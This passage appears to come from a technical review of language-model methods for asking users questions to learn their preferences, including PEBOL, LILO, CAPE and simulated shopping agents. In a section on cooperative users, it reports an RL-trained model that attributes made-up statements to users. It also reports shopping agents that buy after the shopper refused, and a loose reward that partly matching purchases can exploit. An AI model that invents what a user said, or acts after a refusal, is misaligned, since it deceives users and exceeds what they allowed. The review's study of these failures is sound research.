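Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran 150 tasks with real products from WebShop, a simulated online store. GPT-4 also played the customer. They compared the system with GPT-4 prompted to ask questions as a seller, and with ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. All three used the same procedure to turn answers into a final choice, so only the questions differed. The system found the right product more often after three questions than either alternative did after four.

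In one of their examples, GPT-4 with plain prompting took five questions to identify one of six phone cases, although three well-chosen questions are always enough. It asked about the material and the phone model, then asked separately whether the case was blue, green or red.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues made the test easier for the system by using the same prompt for the simulated customer as for the simulated buyers, so GPT-4 was predicting its own answers. With real customers, a single wrong prediction would permanently eliminate the right product.

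### PEBOL: a belief about every item

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PEBOL, which estimates how much the user would like each item on a scale from 0 to 1. PEBOL treats elicitation as Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function when each measurement is imprecise and takes substantial time or resources. These methods keep a probability distribution over the function's values and use it to decide where to measure next. In PEBOL, the function is the user's liking for each item, and each measurement is a question.

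The belief about an item is a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of votes for and against the item. Both start at 1, which makes every value equally likely. The expected value is α/(α + β).

A turn goes as follows:

1. A selection rule picks one item, such as the 1941 film *Meet John Doe*.
2. GPT-3.5 reads its description and picks out a feature that it has not asked about before, in three words or fewer. Here it picked "patriotism".
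3. GPT-3.5 turns the feature into a yes-or-no question about whether the user is interested in patriotic films.
4. A smaller language model compares the answer with the description of every item, using textual entailment. One text entails another if the second follows from the first. A description of *The Lion King* entails "animated", for example, and a description of *Titanic* does not. The model gives a probability w that the item's description entails the user's preference.
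5. The program adds w to the item's α and 1 − w to its β.

For a user who wants something animated, w might be 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.05 for *Titanic*. The expected value of *The Lion King* then rises from 0.5 to 1.9/3 ≈ 0.63, and that of *Titanic* falls from 0.5 to 1.05/3 = 0.35.

### Choosing which item to ask about

The selection rule has to balance exploration and exploitation. For example, say one restaurant has four votes for and two against on top of the starting values, so its expected value is 0.63. The agent knows nothing about a second restaurant, so its expected value is 0.5. Under the greedy rule, which always picks the higher expected value, the agent would ask only about the first.

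Thompson sampling draws one random value from each item's distribution and picks the item with the highest draw. It would pick the unknown restaurant about 38% of the time, and less often as evidence against that restaurant built up.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the item with the highest plausible value, such as the 90th percentile of its distribution. The 90th percentile is 0.83 for the first restaurant and 0.90 for the second, so this rule would pick the second, unknown one.

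Austin and colleagues tested these rules on separate sets of 100 restaurants, 100 films and 100 recipes. GPT-3.5 simulated 100 users, each of whom wanted one item and answered ten questions. They compared the rules with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro prompted with all 100 descriptions. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each user. The score is 1 if the right item comes first in the recommendations, ½ if it comes second, and so on, with 0 for anything outside the top ten.

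| Method | Restaurants | Films | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini Pro alone | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| PEBOL, Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| PEBOL, UCB | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| PEBOL, greedy | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| PEBOL, random item | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

PEBOL clearly improved on GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its questions. Its lead over Gemini Pro is convincing only for restaurants, where the 95% intervals still overlap slightly. No single rule was best on all three datasets, so a new shop would not know in advance which to use.

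It is less clear that choosing the item cleverly helped. A random item did about as well as UCB for restaurants and films, though much worse for recipes. UCB also had little chance to explore. Every answer in PEBOL adds one vote to every item, so all items always have the same amount of evidence. The item with the highest expected value therefore also has the highest upper bound, and UCB makes the same choice as the greedy rule except when items tie. This explains why the two rules have almost identical scores.

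Much of the gain depended on the instruction not to repeat earlier features. Without the list of those features, Thompson sampling fell from 0.27 to 0.16 for restaurants, and UCB fell from 0.13 to 0.06 for films. GPT-3.5 working alone also repeated itself. In one conversation it asked the same question twice in a row after the user had said yes.

PEBOL always asks about a feature of an available item, but it doesn't check whether that feature separates the item from the others. It could therefore still ask the useless question about waterproofing. Austin and colleagues suggest showing the model several items at once so that it can ask about their differences.

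Both systems used models that are now old. The frontier models in Potash's 2026 game could separate up to 1,024 paragraphs in a prompt fairly reliably, so the two systems' advantage over plain prompting has probably shrunk.

### LILO: options that require an experiment

Unlike a shop's products, which exist before the conversation starts, the options in *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) are the results of experiments that someone has to run first. In one test problem, an engineer chooses the thickness of five parts in the front of a car, and a simulator calculates the car's mass and two measures of crash safety. The engineer can say what is wrong with a result, but may not be able to write a formula for how much extra weight a safer car is worth.

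LILO repeats these steps:

1. A program picks a batch of designs, and the simulator tests them.
2. A language model reads the results and asks the engineer two questions, such as which results look best or what needs to improve. The engineer replies in ordinary prose.
3. The model goes through up to 64 pairs of results and judges from the engineer's comments which result in each pair the engineer would prefer.
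4. The program fits a Gaussian process to these judgements. This is a statistical model that estimates the value of every possible design, including untested ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar designs have similar values.
5. The program uses the estimates to choose the designs most likely to improve on the best one so far.

The language model therefore only interprets the comments, and the search is standard Bayesian optimisation. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried having the model score each result between 0 and 1, but having it compare pairs worked better. This fits the evidence from hotel rooms and travel times that models identify the direction of a preference better than its size.

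They tested LILO on ten problems, with Llama 3.3 70B as both interpreter and engineer. Two classical methods received exact feedback in every round, either the true value of two results or the correct preference in two pairs. In two model-only methods, Llama picked the next designs itself. These two methods sometimes started well when the quantities had a familiar meaning, but hardly improved after that.

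The next table gives the true value of the best design found after four and eight rounds in three artificial problems, where 1 is the highest possible value.

| Goal | LILO | Classical, two comparisons | Classical, two exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a set of target values | 0.56 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.54 |
| Make every measure high | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Reach a set of thresholds | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.78 → 0.86 |

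LILO was ahead after four rounds in all three, but the method using exact values had caught up in two of them by the eighth. In runs of 16 rounds, the classical methods generally caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. LILO is therefore most useful when each experiment is expensive and there will be only a few rounds.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also found that one message could be as useful as 8 to 16 comparisons or exact values per round. A comment such as "safety matters more than weight" applies to every design, whereas a comparison covers only two. But the simulated engineer could explain its preferences unusually well because it had a description of the true value function and the true value of every result, though its instructions were not to reveal the formula. Its opening message also stated the goal. In the first problem in the table, where LILO had its largest lead, that message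 gave the exact target values, which the classical methods had to discover. A real engineer's comments would probably replace fewer comparisons, but Kobalczyk and colleagues did not test LILO with people.

### Whether knowledge of the domain helps

LILO normally picks its first batch of designs at random. In a separate test, the language model picked them after reading a message with background information. For the artificial problems, the message contained a promising design or range, which the researchers had found by checking 5,000 random designs against the true values. Because this hint came from outside the model, the results on these problems are little evidence of the model's own knowledge.

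For the car and room-temperature problems, the message instead explained what the quantities meant. Llama then had to use its knowledge of cars or comfort to suggest good designs. These starting designs were better than random ones, and the advantage continued in later rounds.

This is reasonable evidence that pretrained knowledge helps at a cold start, but the messages supplied some of that knowledge. The message for a car's side-impact test, for instance, included the information that thicker parts may improve safety but add weight. A version with only the names of the parts would have shown more clearly how much of the benefit came from pretraining.

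### When the list is too long

The computation per turn grows with the number of items. With eight candidate questions and ten products, the system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues needs 80 simulated answers before asking a question. With 10,000 products, it would need 80,000. PEBOL writes a question from only one item's description, so a longer list doesn't make that step harder. But after every answer, it must run an entailment check on each item, which Austin and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

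A recommender can save work by having the language model rate only a few items and estimating the rest from those ratings. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does this for single requests, such as "family friendly cities for vacations". An ordinary search ranks all the passages that describe the cities, and a language model then rates a small sample of them for relevance. A Gaussian process uses these ratings to estimate the relevance of passages with similar meanings. In a timing test with 100,000 passages and 50 ratings, this estimation added less than a tenth of a second.

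The sample should include some passages from below the top search results. A family may care about playgrounds, nature walks and hospitals, but passages about hospitals may look nothing like the request. Accuracy improved when about 30% of the sample came at random from further down the ranking, as long as the range included more than 5,000 passages. This random sampling explores the catalogue without asking the user any questions. Liu and colleagues did not test it in a conversation, where the system would have to update its ratings after each answer.

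LILO saves work in a similar way. Eight rounds of eight designs produce 64 results and 2,016 possible pairs, of which the model judges at most 64. Choosing pairs likely to include the best results helped when Kobalczyk and colleagues cut the number of judgements further.

Generating the questions can also take less computation. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a recommender that drafts candidate questions from templates, scores them by expected information gain, and has a language model write out only the highest-scoring one. If the catalogue records features in a table, the program may not need a model to predict the answers either. The system in *Automatic Construction of Persian E-Commerce Dialogue Datasets for Conversational Product Search* looks up features in the catalogue, such as which products are wide. When a product's entry is blank, it uses the share of the whole catalogue that has the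 feature.

An agent can also generate its own candidates instead of using the list, as BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, does in the animal game. A shop's agent that did this might ask questions that only distinguish between products the shop does not sell.

### When the model misjudges the buyer

The 2023 system's strict elimination would be risky with real customers. If errors were independent and occurred at the rates Zou and colleagues measured, the system would eliminate the right product within four questions in 40–53% of conversations.

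The Persian shopping system assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. For a yes-or-no feature, a mismatch lowers a product's probability ninefold relative to a product that matches, but later answers can raise it again. An answer of "don't know" leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the phone-case example, the leather case fell to 0.07 after the first answer. If the next answer had a probability of 0.9 for the leather case, 0.5 for the third case and 0.1 for the rugged one, the leather case would recover to 0.21, level with the rugged one. BED-LLM does drop candidates, but only when the model assigns the user's answer a very low probability for that candidate.

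PEBOL tolerates wrong answers best, because a mismatch counts as only one vote against an item. When Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the answers with random ones, at least one version of PEBOL still beat both models on every dataset. But PEBOL also gives too little weight to an answer that should rule an item out. After ten questions, a chicken recipe that fits everything except the user's wish for a vegetarian meal would have an expected value of about 0.83, ranking above a vegetarian recipe that misses on two minor points and has a value of 0.75.

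LILO's Gaussian process also allows for mistakes in Llama's judgements of pairs, which were right about 85% of the time after the first round and over 90% later, at least in the artificial problems. *GUIDE* also accepts free-text remarks, and limits how far any one remark can shift its estimates.

These safeguards work best when the errors are random. But a model may make the same mistake about every customer. For example, it may assume that anyone who needs a wide boot will say so when asked about fit, when many just say that their boots hurt. Asking the model again would probably not help, since Zou and Liu found that a model's errors hardly change from one answer to the next. The shop would need records of how actual buyers answered and what they then chose.

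## CAPE: learning from other people's preferences

Records of real answers can correct a language model that misjudges every buyer in the same way. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on many people's answers to a large set of questions, then uses what the model has learned to decide what to ask someone new.

One example is a student who cannot work out how to share 3.9 litres of juice among 13 friends. The trouble could be division or decimals. Sharing nine apples among three friends needs division but no decimals, so it makes a good next question.

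### Predicting the next answer

Adaptive elicitation trains the model once and then repeats three steps for each new person:

1. In training, the system joins each person's questions and answers into one text, in random order. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, learns to predict each answer from the ones before it.
2. For a new person, the model goes through a bank of candidate questions and predicts how likely each possible reply is.
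3. It adds these replies to the conversation one at a time and checks how certain it would then be about a separate set of target questions.
4. It asks the candidate that should reduce its uncertainty the most, and adds the real reply to the conversation.

A candidate question is scored by its expected information gain about the answers to the target questions, rather than about the hidden preferences θ, so the model never has to describe a person's political views or mathematical ability. If it could predict every answer someone would give, there would be nothing left to learn about that person except random variation.

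Wang and colleagues tested the method on a survey of Americans' political opinions (1,498 questions), students' answers from an online tutoring service (938 maths questions) and a game of 20 Questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the game's answers, to 1,200 questions about each of 800 objects. In each trial, the model being tested chose questions to ask from 20 candidates and predicted the answers to five others, for a person or object that was not in its training data. The table shows accuracy after four questions in the two tasks that used real people's answers.

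| Method | Political survey | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, random questions | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| Trained Llama, questions similar to the targets | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Adaptive elicitation | 59.9% | 67.8% |

These figures combine the effects of training and of choosing questions well. To separate them, Wang and colleagues also tested their trained model with random questions. Choosing questions well helped most when the person's answer to a target question was rare (given by fewer than 30% of people). The improvement over random questions was more than ten times as large for rare answers as for all answers in maths and 20 Questions, and five times as large in the survey. This makes sense because the training data alone predict a typical person fairly well.

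Choosing good questions also depended on the training. When Llama simulated the replies in 20 Questions without this training, accuracy on rare answers was almost 15% lower with the questions it chose than with random questions. Pretrained knowledge still mattered. With the same training data, accuracy after four questions was 52% for GPT-2, 61% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 74% for the one with 8 billion.

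In every comparison, planning several questions ahead did better than choosing each question greedily. Wang and colleagues prove that greedy selection captures at least 63% of the information in the best possible set of questions if returns diminish, meaning that earlier answers never make a later one more informative. An assumption of this kind fails in Boutilier's ring example, where questions have value only as a series.

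### From one answer to a whole profile

CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), by Bose and colleagues, also learns from other people's preferences, but it needs a far smaller model. It deals with how people like an assistant to explain things. For example, a physical therapist who asks how to treat lower back pain may want anatomical detail, while a patient who asks the same question may want plain instructions.

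Each problem comes with a list of criteria, such as technical depth or humour. A person's profile records which criteria they care about and how much of each they want, on a scale from 1 to 5. CAPE first learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. With a new user, it asks about one criterion at a time, updates its estimate of their profile by Bayes' rule, and then predicts the whole profile, including the criteria it never asked about. A language model then writes a response to suit this profile.

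Suppose there are only two types of user, A and B, and a new user is equally likely to be either. The earlier profiles give these probabilities:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Wants worked examples | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wants technical depth | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Before any question, the chance that the user wants technical depth is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. CAPE asks about worked examples, and the user says yes. The probability of type A becomes

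$$P(A \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

and the forecast for technical depth rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the user had said no, it would have fallen to 0.42. Either way, the assistant has learned something about depth without spending a question on it.

Bose and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the question. One is to ask about the criterion with the most uncertain answer. Here that is worked examples, where yes and no are equally likely (1 bit of entropy), just ahead of technical depth (0.97 bits). Another is to ask about the criterion expected to reveal most about the user's type. That would be technical depth, with an expected information gain of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.28 for worked examples.

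CAPE did worse in every domain with user types than with linear regression, so the main results come from the regression version. For each criterion, a formula predicts the user's value from what the user has revealed about the other 14 criteria on the list. Each of those 14 has two inputs, one for whether its value is known and one for the value itself, so with a constant the formula has 29 parameters. There are about 400 criteria in total, which makes roughly 12,000 parameters.

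### PrefDisco

The problems and users come from *PrefDisco*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues in which models asked too few questions. It turns ten existing reasoning tests into tests of personalisation. Language models invented 100 personas and decided what each would want from the answer to a given problem. One persona is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who needs help with a maths problem about students at a party. She wants step-by-step explanations, pictures and comparisons with gardening.

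GPT-4.1 marks how well a response suits the user on each relevant criterion, and a weighted average gives the score S. Every model answers each problem in three ways. It gives a generic answer, an answer after questioning the user, and an answer with the user's full preferences in its prompt. The result for questioning is

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{asked}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{generic}}}$$

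If the generic answer scores 3.0, the answer after questions scores 3.6 and the answer with full preferences scores 4.5, the result is 40. A negative result means that the model would have done better without asking questions.

This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a test, or 29%. Each combination's score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that made things worse could be higher or lower than 29%. Logic and competition maths had the most failures, with 11 and 10 of the 21 models below zero. The highest score for any combination was only 40.

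Personalising also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of problems when they gave generic answers, 61.8% when they had the user's full preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at personalising answers while keeping them accurate.

### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues used four of the ten tests, covering medicine, competition maths, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems per test and 50 users per problem. They removed the most common criteria to make users' preferences harder to guess, and gave every method a list of 15 criteria to ask about. A typical user cared about only two to four of them. After five questions, each method passed a profile of the user to GPT-4.1, which wrote the response.

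The main baseline was Llama 3.1 8B trained by RL with the final alignment score as its reward. Bose and colleagues also tested the same model with only a prompt, and CollabLLM, a version trained to be a good conversation partner in general. They also tried asking no questions and assuming every user had the population's average preferences. Scores use the same scale as in *PrefDisco*, where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user.

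| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Prompted Llama | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama trained by RL | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat the RL model by 12 points with 12,000 parameters instead of 8 billion. Predicting from the population average, without asking anything, also beat the RL model by 7 points, so CAPE's five questions added about 5 points. Many users would probably rather have a response written for the average person than answer five questions about style first. But that average gain may hide larger gains for people with unusual tastes, since Wang and colleagues found that choosing questions helped such people most.

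The RL model was also at a disadvantage. Its instructions were to include a preference in the profile only if the conversation had given evidence for it, and GPT-4.1 used neutral defaults for everything else, whereas CAPE's profile covered all the criteria. The comparison would have been fairer if the RL model had filled the gaps with population averages.

The same problem affects the comparison of how many questions each method needs. On the social and common-sense problems, the RL model did not match CAPE's one-question result even after asking 15 questions. Bose and colleagues therefore describe CAPE as more than 15 times as efficient. But on these problems the population average was already well ahead of the RL model's five-question score.

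CAPE also adapted more to its users. When two users gave different answers to the same question, its next question differed 39–62% of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 0–28% for the RL model. In one example, one user rated conversational tone 5 and another rated it 1. CAPE asked the first about humour and the second about formal definitions, while the RL model asked both about academic citations. In a medical problem, the RL model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions.

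However, this flexibility explains little of CAPE's success. When CAPE chose its questions at random, its responses scored only 0.01 lower on a five-point scale in every domain, which is within the noise. By another measure, five well-chosen questions were about as useful as six random ones. CollabLLM adapted 28–44% of the time and still had the lowest average score. CAPE's adaptation figures for maths and social reasoning may also be inflated, because the rule it used there picks questions partly at random, so two users can get different questions by chance.

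Most of the benefit of the conversation came from the correlations. Without them, CAPE improved very slowly on the population average however many questions it asked. Only two to four of the 15 criteria are relevant, so most direct questions get the reply that the user has no strong preference. Using each informative answer to infer preferences on the other criteria therefore helps a great deal.

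### How many conversations reinforcement learning needs

Bose and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the RL model's weak result. Five questions from a list of 15 can be asked in 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 360,360 different sequences, and each conversation produces a single score that doesn't show which question helped. They conclude that the number of conversations RL needs grows exponentially with the number of questions. The number of profiles CAPE needs grows only polynomially with the number of criteria and does not depend on how many questions it asks.

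The exponential claim does not follow from the number of sequences, because a learner does not have to try them all. If a question about tone is useful, every conversation that includes it provides some evidence that it is useful. The formal version of the argument also contains a factor for the problem's complexity, and Bose and colleagues do not work out how fast it grows.

Other theoretical work is more favourable to RL. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that receive a reward only at the end of each episode. They proved that such a learner can find a nearly optimal strategy in roughly

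$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. H is the number of steps, ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, and d measures the complexity of the functions that the learner fits to its data. C_cov, the coverability, is larger when different strategies lead to very different situations. If the other terms stayed the same, going from five questions to ten would multiply the number of episodes by eight, which is far from exponential growth.

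Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a similar conclusion for learning from recorded episodes. If the records cover enough situations, learning from final rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a reward at every step. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

These results do not settle the matter, because coverability can be very large. If the learner might follow any strategy, and every possible conversation counts as a separate situation, C_cov grows with the number of question sequences, which is again exponential in the length of the conversation. Chen and colleagues also found a problem in which learning from final rewards is exponentially harder than learning from rewards at every step. But that problem has only two steps, and the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions in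 the reward.

The worst case, in which every conversation is unrelated to the others, is a poor description of a pretrained language model. Pretraining already links users who want much the same thing, such as one who asks for plain words and one who dislikes jargon. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that, in a simplified setting, starting from a model that hardly ever produces good responses increases the computation needed for training, but not necessarily the amount of data.

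The experiments do not look exponential either. RL raised Llama's average score from 25.3 to 68.5 in Bose and colleagues' own tests. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an image assistant with only a final reward, and it also improved greatly.

Complete profiles are still much easier to learn from. One profile can provide a separate value for each criterion, while a five-question conversation gives the RL model one score for everything it did. This is a good practical reason to prefer CAPE's approach when complete profiles are available. Bose and colleagues propose a better test of RL that would give it the same information. They would keep CAPE's model of the user fixed and train only the choice of questions, with a reward after every turn. Random questions did almost as well as chosen ones, so RL may have little left to gain in these tasks.

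### Statements the user never made

In the main tests, the simulated users answered briefly and volunteered nothing. Bose and colleagues also trained an RL model with more cooperative users, who added a sentence or two to each answer. This model learned to attribute made-up statements to the user.

In one conversation, the user is a violin maker from Kraków, and the problem is a psychiatric case. The model's first question begins "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", although the user never mentioned one. The other four questions also refer to statements the user never made, including one about the user's knowledge of complications from blood transfusions. The simulated user never objects. Four of the five answers contain no useful information, and the model does not find out that this user wants symptoms grouped into patterns and wants time to take them in.

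The reward depended on the final response, so training did not directly penalise false statements in questions. A real customer would probably object to such a statement, or lose trust in the assistant. A simple safeguard would be a second model that checks each claim about the user against the conversation.

### Where the profiles came from

CAPE learns from complete profiles, which requires finding out what each person in the training data thinks about every relevant criterion. This took little effort in *PrefDisco*, because GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made up the people and their preferences. CAPE was therefore learning which preferences these models tend to combine. Its data came from the models' internal knowledge, although they took the form of external records of other users.

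The tests show that a very simple program can learn such correlations and use them, but they are weaker evidence that real preferences are as easy to predict. GPT-4o underestimated how much real travellers differ, and if the invented users are also too much alike, the population average will look better than it would with real people. As a check on *PrefDisco*, three graduate students judged which criteria mattered for 20 of its problems, but they agreed only moderately. Bose and colleagues split their data by problem rather than by person, so the same personas may appear in both training and testing.

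CAPE's list of criteria is fixed in advance, like OPEN's ten features, so CAPE cannot ask about anything else. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and the automatic discovery of new criteria to future work. Their simulated users also answer more consistently than real people would.

Adaptive elicitation is closer to what a shop could use. It also chooses from a fixed bank of questions, but two of its three datasets contain real people's answers. It can train on whatever questions each person happened to answer, so a boot shop could start with a few answers from each past customer.

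## Training shopping agents in simulated stores

PEBOL starts with a list of products and CAPE with a list of criteria. In a large online store, an agent has to find the products itself, which it can do during the conversation. If it searches before asking and finds eight boots that are all waterproof, it can ask about width rather than waterproofing. Training can teach an agent when to search and when to ask, but this requires a store to practise in and a shopper available for thousands of bad conversations.

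In *ShopSimulator*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated store from products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The full catalogue has 1.3 million products, but searching it was slow, so the experiments used about 24,000. The narrowest categories each have around 120 similar products, so an agent that finds the right category still has to choose among them.

Annotators wrote each request with one product in mind and checked that no similar product also fitted. One request is for genuine wide-fitting badminton shoes with cushioning and good wear resistance, unisex, in blue and white, size 40, for up to 550 yuan. At each step the agent takes one of these actions:

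- It asks the shopper a question.
- It searches the catalogue by keyword.
- It clicks on something on the page, such as a product or a size.
- It buys a product, which ends the episode.

In multi-turn tasks, the language model Qwen3-235B plays the shopper. It is told to start with a vague request, give details only when the agent asks, and refuse to buy until the agent has learned every detail. In single-turn tasks, the agent reads the whole request at the start and works alone. Both kinds of task have a personalised version, in which some preferences appear only in a profile of the shopper. The badminton player's profile, for example, lists favourite colours and brands.

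These profiles can reveal a lot about the target product. A language model drafted them from the target products and requests, and annotators then revised them. For example, the badminton player's recent searches include "Authentic YONEX wide-last sports shoes", which nearly identifies the right product.

### Two ways to score a purchase

An agent that earned a reward only for a perfect purchase would seldom earn one early in training, so Wang and colleagues gave partial credit. They compared two formulas. The loose reward adds up the requirements that the purchase meets:

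$$R_{\text{loose}} = r_{\text{cat}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + p}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

Here n_att is the number of attributes the shopper wants, such as cushioning, and m_att is how many of them the product has. n_opt and m_opt are the corresponding counts for options the agent selects, such as size and colour. The price term p is 1 if the product is within budget and 0 if not, and r_cat is 1 for the right kind of product and lower for others.

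The strict reward multiplies the parts instead:

$$R_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{cat}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}}}{n_{\text{att}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{opt}}}{n_{\text{opt}}} \cdot p$$

Suppose the badminton player wants four attributes and two options, and the agent buys shoes that are right except for the size. The loose reward is (4 + 1 + 1)/7 ≈ 0.86 and the strict reward is 1 × ½ × 1 = 0.5. If the colour is wrong too, the loose reward is still 0.71, but the strict reward falls to 0. An agent can therefore earn a fairly high loose reward by buying cushioned badminton shoes in any size and colour.

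### What training changed

An episode counts as a success only if the purchase meets every requirement. Without extra training, GPT-5 had the best average success rate over the four kinds of task, at 33%, while the small open model Qwen3-8B averaged 13%. Wang and colleagues report that models do worse when they have to ask for the details. This was true of most models, but Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 30% to 38%. Even so, nearly 80% of its buying mistakes were purchases it made without confirming the details or after the shopper had refused. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

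The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B separately for each kind of task. In the SFT stage, it learned to imitate 6,000 successful episodes by GPT-4.1. In the RL stage, it made eight attempts at each task and learned by comparing their scores, like the image assistant trained by Pranav M R and colleagues. Each of the 200 training steps used 32 tasks, for a total of 51,200 attempts. The table shows success rates. The combined method uses the strict reward.

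| Task | Untrained | SFT | RL, loose reward | RL, strict reward | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 14.1% | 32.5% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
| Single-turn, with profile | 17.2% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
| Multi-turn | 6.5% | 29.3% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| Multi-turn, with profile | 13.6% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

The combination was the best training method throughout, and it beat GPT-5 on everything except single-turn tasks without a profile. The model trained with SFT alone beat GPT-4.1, the model it imitated, on all four kinds of task, probably because the researchers had thrown out GPT-4.1's failures. The strict reward did better than the loose one on three kinds of task and about the same on the fourth.

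Wang and colleagues' explanation for the results is that SFT teaches the agent the workflow, and RL then teaches it to use the shopper's preferences. RL strengthens only what the agent already does some of the time, and an untrained agent seldom gets through a whole conversation, search and purchase correctly. If every task were equally hard, the untrained agent, with a success rate of 6.5%, would fail all eight attempts on about 59% of tasks. On those tasks, RL would have only partial matches to learn from. The SFT agent, with a success rate of 29.3%, would fail all eight attempts on only about 6% of tasks.

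The single-turn results support the part about preferences. Without a profile, SFT scored slightly higher than RL, but with one, RL scored 7 points higher. RL also reduced errors in using the profile, such as ignoring a known preference or treating a mild one as a strict requirement, while SFT hardly reduced them. But because the profiles contain strong hints about the target, some of this gain may come from learning to spot them.

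This account fits the multi-turn tasks less well. Without profiles, the SFT agent bought something in only 62% of episodes, compared with 69% for the untrained agent and 97% for the RL agent. But 47% of the SFT agent's purchases met every requirement, compared with 23% of the RL agent's. In these conversations, imitation seems to have taught the agent to choose products that met the requirements, while RL seems to have taught it to complete a purchase. The combined agent bought something in 98% of episodes, and 36% of those purchases met every requirement.

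It is also unclear how much the agent learned about asking good questions. The simulated shopper insists on passing on every detail, so the agent has good reason to ask about everything. The only penalty for a question is that it uses one of the 40 steps allowed in a multi-turn task. An agent trained this way may not know which questions to ask a shopper who will answer only three. Wang and colleagues measured how training changed the agent's purchases, but not whether the agent began to base its questions on what it had found in the catalogue.

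### Preferences in old conversations

The profiles in *ShopSimulator* are ready-made summaries, which a real assistant often lacks. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping Companion*, instead hid the preferences in a user's old conversations. Each user has about 56 conversations, on subjects such as recipes and birthday plans, and only a small part of them mention preferences for the current purchase. The agent can search and open these conversations, and it can also search about 1.3 million products from the shopping site Lazada and open their pages. In half of the tasks the agent has to find one product, and in the other half it has to find several that fit a budget and qualify for a voucher.

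GPT-5 succeeded on 64.5% of the 200 test tasks. Its success rate rose to 70% when a simulated user told it which kinds of preference it had missed or got wrong, and to 79% when it received the relevant conversations directly. Finding the preferences was therefore only part of the difficulty. In many of its failures, GPT-5 recommended a product without checking its features or its seller. In others, it misunderstood a preference early and then spent the rest of the episode searching for the wrong thing.

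A reward for the final recommendation does not separate these mistakes. Suppose an agent finds the right conversation, learns that the user needs wide shoes, and then recommends a pair without opening the product page to check. If the shoes are narrow, the low reward discourages the useful memory search as well as the careless recommendation. Yu and colleagues therefore also score each use of a tool, u:

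$$r(u) = \frac{\text{relevant results}}{\text{all results returned or opened}}$$

For memory, the relevant results are the conversations that contain the preferences. For products, they are the products the researchers had in mind when they created the task. If the agent opens two old conversations and only one contains the preferences, the score is 0.5.

The program averages these scores over the episode and adds the average to the reward for the final answer. The average doesn't show which search was useful, but when the agent makes many attempts at the same task, those with better searches score higher even if they all end with the wrong shoes. This partly addresses the problem of a single final score, which Bose and colleagues raised about RL for questions without a catalogue.

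Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than the one in *ShopSimulator*, succeeded on 25% of tasks before training and 51.5% after SFT. RL with a reward for the answer raised this to 59.5%, and adding the tool scores raised it to 63.5%, almost as high as GPT-5. The last gain is eight more tasks out of 200, so it could be partly chance. The agent also used its tools slightly less often, 8.5 times per episode instead of 9.2. It did better than GPT-5 on single products (84% against 75%) but worse on the voucher tasks (43% against 54%).

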